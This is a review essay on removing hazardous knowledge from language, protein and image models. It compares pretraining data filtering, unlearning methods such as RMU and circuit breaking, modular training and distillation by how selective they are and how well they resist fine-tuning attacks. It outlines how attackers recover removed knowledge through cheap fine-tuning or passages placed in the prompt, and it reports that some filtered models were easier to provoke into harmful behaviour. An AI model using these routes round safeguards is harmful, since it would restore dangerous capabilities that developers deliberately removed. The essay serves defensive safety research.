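*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences and help biologists predict the effects of mutations. The researchers trained versions of ESM-2 with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. Filtering was very selective, changing loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008, while the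 damage on viral proteins grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the excluded data restored the lost performance, and for the largest model this took less than $80 of computing.

Maiwald and colleagues' results also bear on late editing. In their model with 650 million parameters, the extra loss that filtering caused on viral proteins grew at every measured checkpoint through the end of training, while the extra loss on other proteins stayed below 0.006. A perfect edit would have to remove the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, so it would have more to remove late in training but could still do almost no harm elsewhere. The results don't show whether any real method could come close to this, and Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind.

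### Why the resistance figures don't compare

Taken at face value, the published figures suggest that filtering resists anything from 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to more than 300 million.

| Study | Parameters | Filtered subject | Fine-tuning that filtering withstood | Fine-tuning that the comparison method withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | medicine | 0.10 million tokens | 0.15 million (RMU on top of filtering) |
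| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | biology | 85 to 92 million tokens | 13 million (RMU) |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | dual-use biology | at least 305 million tokens | less than a tenth as much (circuit breaking) |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | medicine | 1.5 times RMU for documents, 13 times for the stricter token filter | RMU is the unit |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | viral proteins | 47 to 79 dollars of computing | none |

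The studies differ in how they judge that a filtered model has caught up with an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to specialised questions, while most of the others checked when the loss on ordinary text about the subject matched that of an unfiltered model. A model can lower its loss on research articles by picking up their style before it has learned much of their content. In the experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, the unfiltered model had learned its medicine from educational web pages, but the attacker fine-tuned on the same kind of research text that the test used. That probably made it easy for the filtered model to catch up. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested on Wikipedia, so their attacker did not have this advantage. Their unfiltered model had also read about 137 million tokens of biology, so it is plausible that the filtered model needed 85 to 92 million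 tokens to catch up.

The strength of the attack matters as well, because a poorly tuned attack makes any safeguard look durable. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, gave the attacker whichever learning rate worked fastest. O'Brien and colleagues used a single learning rate and acknowledge that a different attack might recover more than theirs did.

Ratios from within a single study are safer, but they also vary between studies. Document filtering lasted 1.5 times as long as RMU in Rathi and Radford's study and more than six times as long in Shilov and colleagues'. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining tokens, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. This may be because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model size on the same number of tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more.

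This evidence supports only the fairly weak claim that models never trained on the data take longer to learn a subject than models trained on the data and then put through unlearning. The size of the difference depends on the experiment.

### What filtering depends on

Filtering doesn't require knowing how the model encodes a concept. It doesn't matter whether the model separates virology from immunology early, late or never, so the uncertain evidence about timing is no argument against filtering. Filtering does require good labels, and a pretraining corpus is so large that these have to come from classifiers that use little compute.

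According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Missing hazardous documents is also a problem. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more text could compensate, but it hurt performance in all areas. Larger models lost less because they could use the remaining text to relearn the subjects that were meant to be kept.

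Labels may also be harder to produce for the most capable models. Rathi and Radford got their labels from models far more capable than the ones they trained, but a frontier developer has no stronger model to use. Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses, in which case filtering would start to get worse with scale instead of better.

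When Shilov and colleagues removed only the articles labelled as biology, the model's loss on medicine, chemistry and earth science rose above that of the unfiltered model. Even a perfect late edit would cause some of this damage. The rest comes from discarding documents that were mostly about something else, which a late edit could in principle avoid. This is the best remaining argument for removing knowledge after training.

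Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and their filtered models answered well when they could read the passage. Circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts how the model processes the subject, wherever the text comes from. However, no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Someone who already has the right passage may gain little from the model's help, but this is less reassuring if the model can search for passages itself.

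### Separating the subject during training

Methods such as SGTM are a compromise between filtering and late editing. They train a hazardous subject into its own parameters and then delete those parameters, so developers don't have to find a separation between hazardous and other knowledge after training.

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters on Wikipedia. The weak filter removed articles labelled as biology, and the strict one also removed the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and earth science. For any given loss on other subjects, SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did, and this held when they measured loss only on the neighbouring subjects. The SGTM model knew more about those subjects than the strictly filtered model and less about biology than the weakly filtered one.

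SGTM's advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. In the experiment on removing Spanish from a bilingual model, filtering lost much of its effect when even a few Spanish documents were unlabelled. SGTM removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering at every labelling error rate above zero, but it also made the model worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its loss on English was about that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training. On Wikipedia the penalty was smaller, equivalent to about 5% of the training compute.

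SGTM also withstood about seven times as much fine-tuning as RMU, but the strict filter withstood just as much as SGTM and the weak one nearly as much. SGTM and filtering are probably durable for the same reason, since very little biology ever reached the parameters that remain.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every feed-forward layer. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module but only sometimes trains the shared parameters. One training run can then produce a model with the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and a model without it for the public. In a test with models of 800 million parameters and four specialised subjects, one GRAM run did about as well as five separately filtered models, which would have taken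 five times the compute.

Each model's score is the fraction of ordinary training that would have given the same loss. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85, where lower is better. The likely reason is absorption, which also helps SGTM.

As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest. GRAM followed the same pattern. Roland and colleagues speculate that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which other text can teach them, while larger models trained on more data improve more by learning facts specific to the subject. If that is right, a subject becomes easier to remove cleanly as models and their training data grow together. This doesn't necessarily mean that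 a subject becomes easier to remove late in a single run, though it would fit with the widening gap in the protein models.

*Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to image generation. Filtering out a picture of a soldier holding a rifle also discards useful information about light, shadow and posture. The researchers instead split each caption in two, sending the part that names the restricted object to a removable branch of the attention layers and the rest to a shared branch. In a small demonstration with handwritten digits, the only thick digits in the training data belonged to the restricted classes 5 to 9. Without the removable branch, the model could draw a thick 4, which it had never seen, but no longer drew 5 to 9.

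In a larger set of captioned photographs, they marked 11 categories as restricted, including some harmless ones chosen to test the method. The table shows how often each model drew a restricted object when asked, and how well it followed other prompts on a standard test.

| Training | Restricted objects drawn | Score on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 56.4% | 84.2 |
| Unrestricted images only | 5.9% | 79.3 |
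| All images, restricted branch removed | 13.3% | 82.3 |

The removable branch recovered more than half of the quality lost to filtering, but the model drew restricted objects over twice as often as the filtered model did. A developer who cared only about the hazard would choose filtering.

One experiment in *Pristine Models* comes close to comparing early separation with late separation. The researchers took a model already trained on all the data, replaced its attention layers with branched ones and trained it on all the data again. A classifier almost never recognised the restricted classes in this model's pictures, so by that measure it suppressed them about as well as the model that had used branches from the start. By other measures it was clearly worse. Its pictures for restricted prompts looked more like real ones, with a precision score of 0.73 against 0.54, where lower is better.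 Sundara Rajan and colleagues suspect that the new layers adapted to the rest of the network, which had already learned the restricted classes, and relearned some of them. If the same is true of language models, separation is easier to build in from the start than to add later, even when the model can be retrained on the whole corpus.

### Unlearning followed by distillation

A late edit might last longer if the developer distilled the edited model into a new one instead of keeping the edited parameters. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the predictions of an existing one (the teacher). *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed why this could matter, starting from the best possible edit.

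They trained a model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another model on the English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions almost exactly matched those of the English-only model on both English and Korean text. Judged by its outputs, the edit was complete and selective. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the edited one learned it much faster, so the knowledge had apparently remained in its parameters. A randomly initialised model trained to match the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

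This is the strongest evidence that precision is not enough. An edit can cause no detectable damage and remove every sign of the target from the model's output, yet still be easy to undo.

The next step was to replace the ideal teacher with an ordinary unlearned model. Lee, Foote and colleagues tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, and distilled each result into a new model. In every case the student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and sometimes nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. They then looked for a cheaper version that doesn't start from nothing. It damages the unlearned model's parameters θ by mixing them with random noise N,

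θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

and then repairs the damage by distilling from the unlearned model. The constant β scales the noise. With α near 0 this is ordinary unlearning, and with α and β both equal to 1 it is training from scratch. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

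More selective editing late in training would be most valuable here, because the student copies the damage to the teacher's other abilities along with its forgetting. On arithmetic, the aim was to remove multiplication and division and keep addition and subtraction. After RMU, the teacher solved only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems and still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems. With the best method, those figures were 80% and 1.3%. Distilling the RMU model gave a less robust student. If finished models were easier to edit precisely than early ones, a developer could make a clean edit at the end of training and then use distillation to make it last.

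One objection is that training a student on the outputs of a teacher edited with RMU is a form of data filtering. The student gets noise on the documents that the teacher detects as harmful and normal predictions on the rest, much as if a classifier had sorted them. A small separate classifier might do the same job with less compute.

When a student model is distilled from a teacher, it can learn hazardous knowledge from the teacher's predictions on harmless text. Suppose the aim is to remove the fact that a certain woman once worked in Leeds, and a harmless sentence says that she worked in York. An unedited teacher will give some probability to "Leeds" as well as "York", so the student can learn the fact even if a filter has removed every sentence that states it. An unlearned teacher should leak less. A developer can also test and adjust an unlearned teacher before distillation, but can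 find out what a filter missed only after training. However, unlearning can hide knowledge without removing it, so a teacher that passes those tests may still leak on text that nobody thought to check.

A more practical objection is that getting about halfway to the robustness of filtering still takes around 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch, which is a lot for a partial fix. The extra compute is smaller for a developer who was already going to distil a smaller, faster model, since only the unlearning step is added. The experiments are also small, and English and Korean are much easier to tell apart than virology and immunology. However, Lee, Foote and colleagues found that their method also made unlearning more robust on the WMDP benchmark, which is closer to a real hazard.

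### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has worked less well for removing tendencies, such as writing abusive text or going along with harmful requests, than for removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that filtered toxic or harmful text from the training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of the Maini models themselves and found that filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning either. This fits the result from Sam and colleagues, whose least safe model was trained only on safe text.

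O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how precise the target is. Specific scientific facts come from a few documents, so a model that never reads them can't easily work the facts out. Abuse takes no special knowledge, and a model can produce it from ordinary words. Seeing examples of bad behaviour may also help a model recognise it. A tendency may come from many documents that each contribute a little, in which case removing a small set of them would have little effect.

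Filtering might leave a model too ignorant of a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The models with the stricter token filter refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused anything else. The document-filtered model, however, refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is much easier than judging whether familiar words are being used abusively. This also explains why the filtered models were poor at telling one medical specialty from another. A developer who filtered out both infectious disease and neurology couldn't rely on refusal training to make the model refuse questions on infectious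 disease but answer those on neurology.

### Who holds the weights

A precise edit may be worth having even if it is fragile, provided people can use the model only through an interface. Outsiders can't change the parameters, and the provider can add classifiers that check requests and answers, so the edit mostly has to withstand clever prompts. Precision matters because the provider's customers include biologists and doctors. Letting customers fine-tune the model on their own data weakens this argument because it removes some of the protection, and the experience with circuit breaking suggests that even innocent customers could undo a safeguard by accident.

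Such a provider could also give the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one, as Rathi and Radford propose. Most of the effect of filtering arises early in training, so they argue that a developer could teach the filtered model the missing subject without starting again, although the same process would still be expensive for an attacker. Filtering does not stop a model from using information it is given, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that this can be useful, because a provider could connect a filtered model to a specialised database only for users it trusts.

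Once the weights are public, durability matters more than precision. A very selective edit does little to stop a determined attacker who can undo it in an afternoon, while a filter that slightly weakens the model's knowledge of biology at least makes the attacker teach it the subject. Suppression during pretraining, as in DETER, may add to the attacker's work. But the computing cost of undoing a filter is still small. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about 50 dollars for an attacker who already had the data and the skill.

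An attacker's main obstacle may be getting the data. O'Brien and colleagues report that the WMDP datasets and tests, which are deliberately fairly harmless, cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how good an attacker's data needs to be. Data is much easier to get for protein models, since most of the relevant sequences are already public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the models or to the most sensitive data. When they excluded only some families of viruses from training, performance fell mostly on those families, so a model doesn't easily make up for restricted data by learning from the rest.

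A developer can use more than one safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues got the best protection across their tests by applying circuit breaking to a filtered model. Filtering made the model resistant to fine-tuning, and circuit breaking made it harder to extract answers by putting example questions or passages in the prompt. If late edits turn out to be more precise, circuit breaking would remove less of the model's other knowledge, but it still couldn't replace filtering for a model with public weights.

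Filtering can't help with a hazard that nobody recognised before training. A provider that controls access to its model can apply a quick but shallow edit as soon as it learns of the problem, then use distillation or a new training run for a lasting fix. A late edit is the only immediate option here, so any gain in its precision would be useful. The developer of a model with public weights can release an edited version, but people can keep using the copies they have already downloaded.
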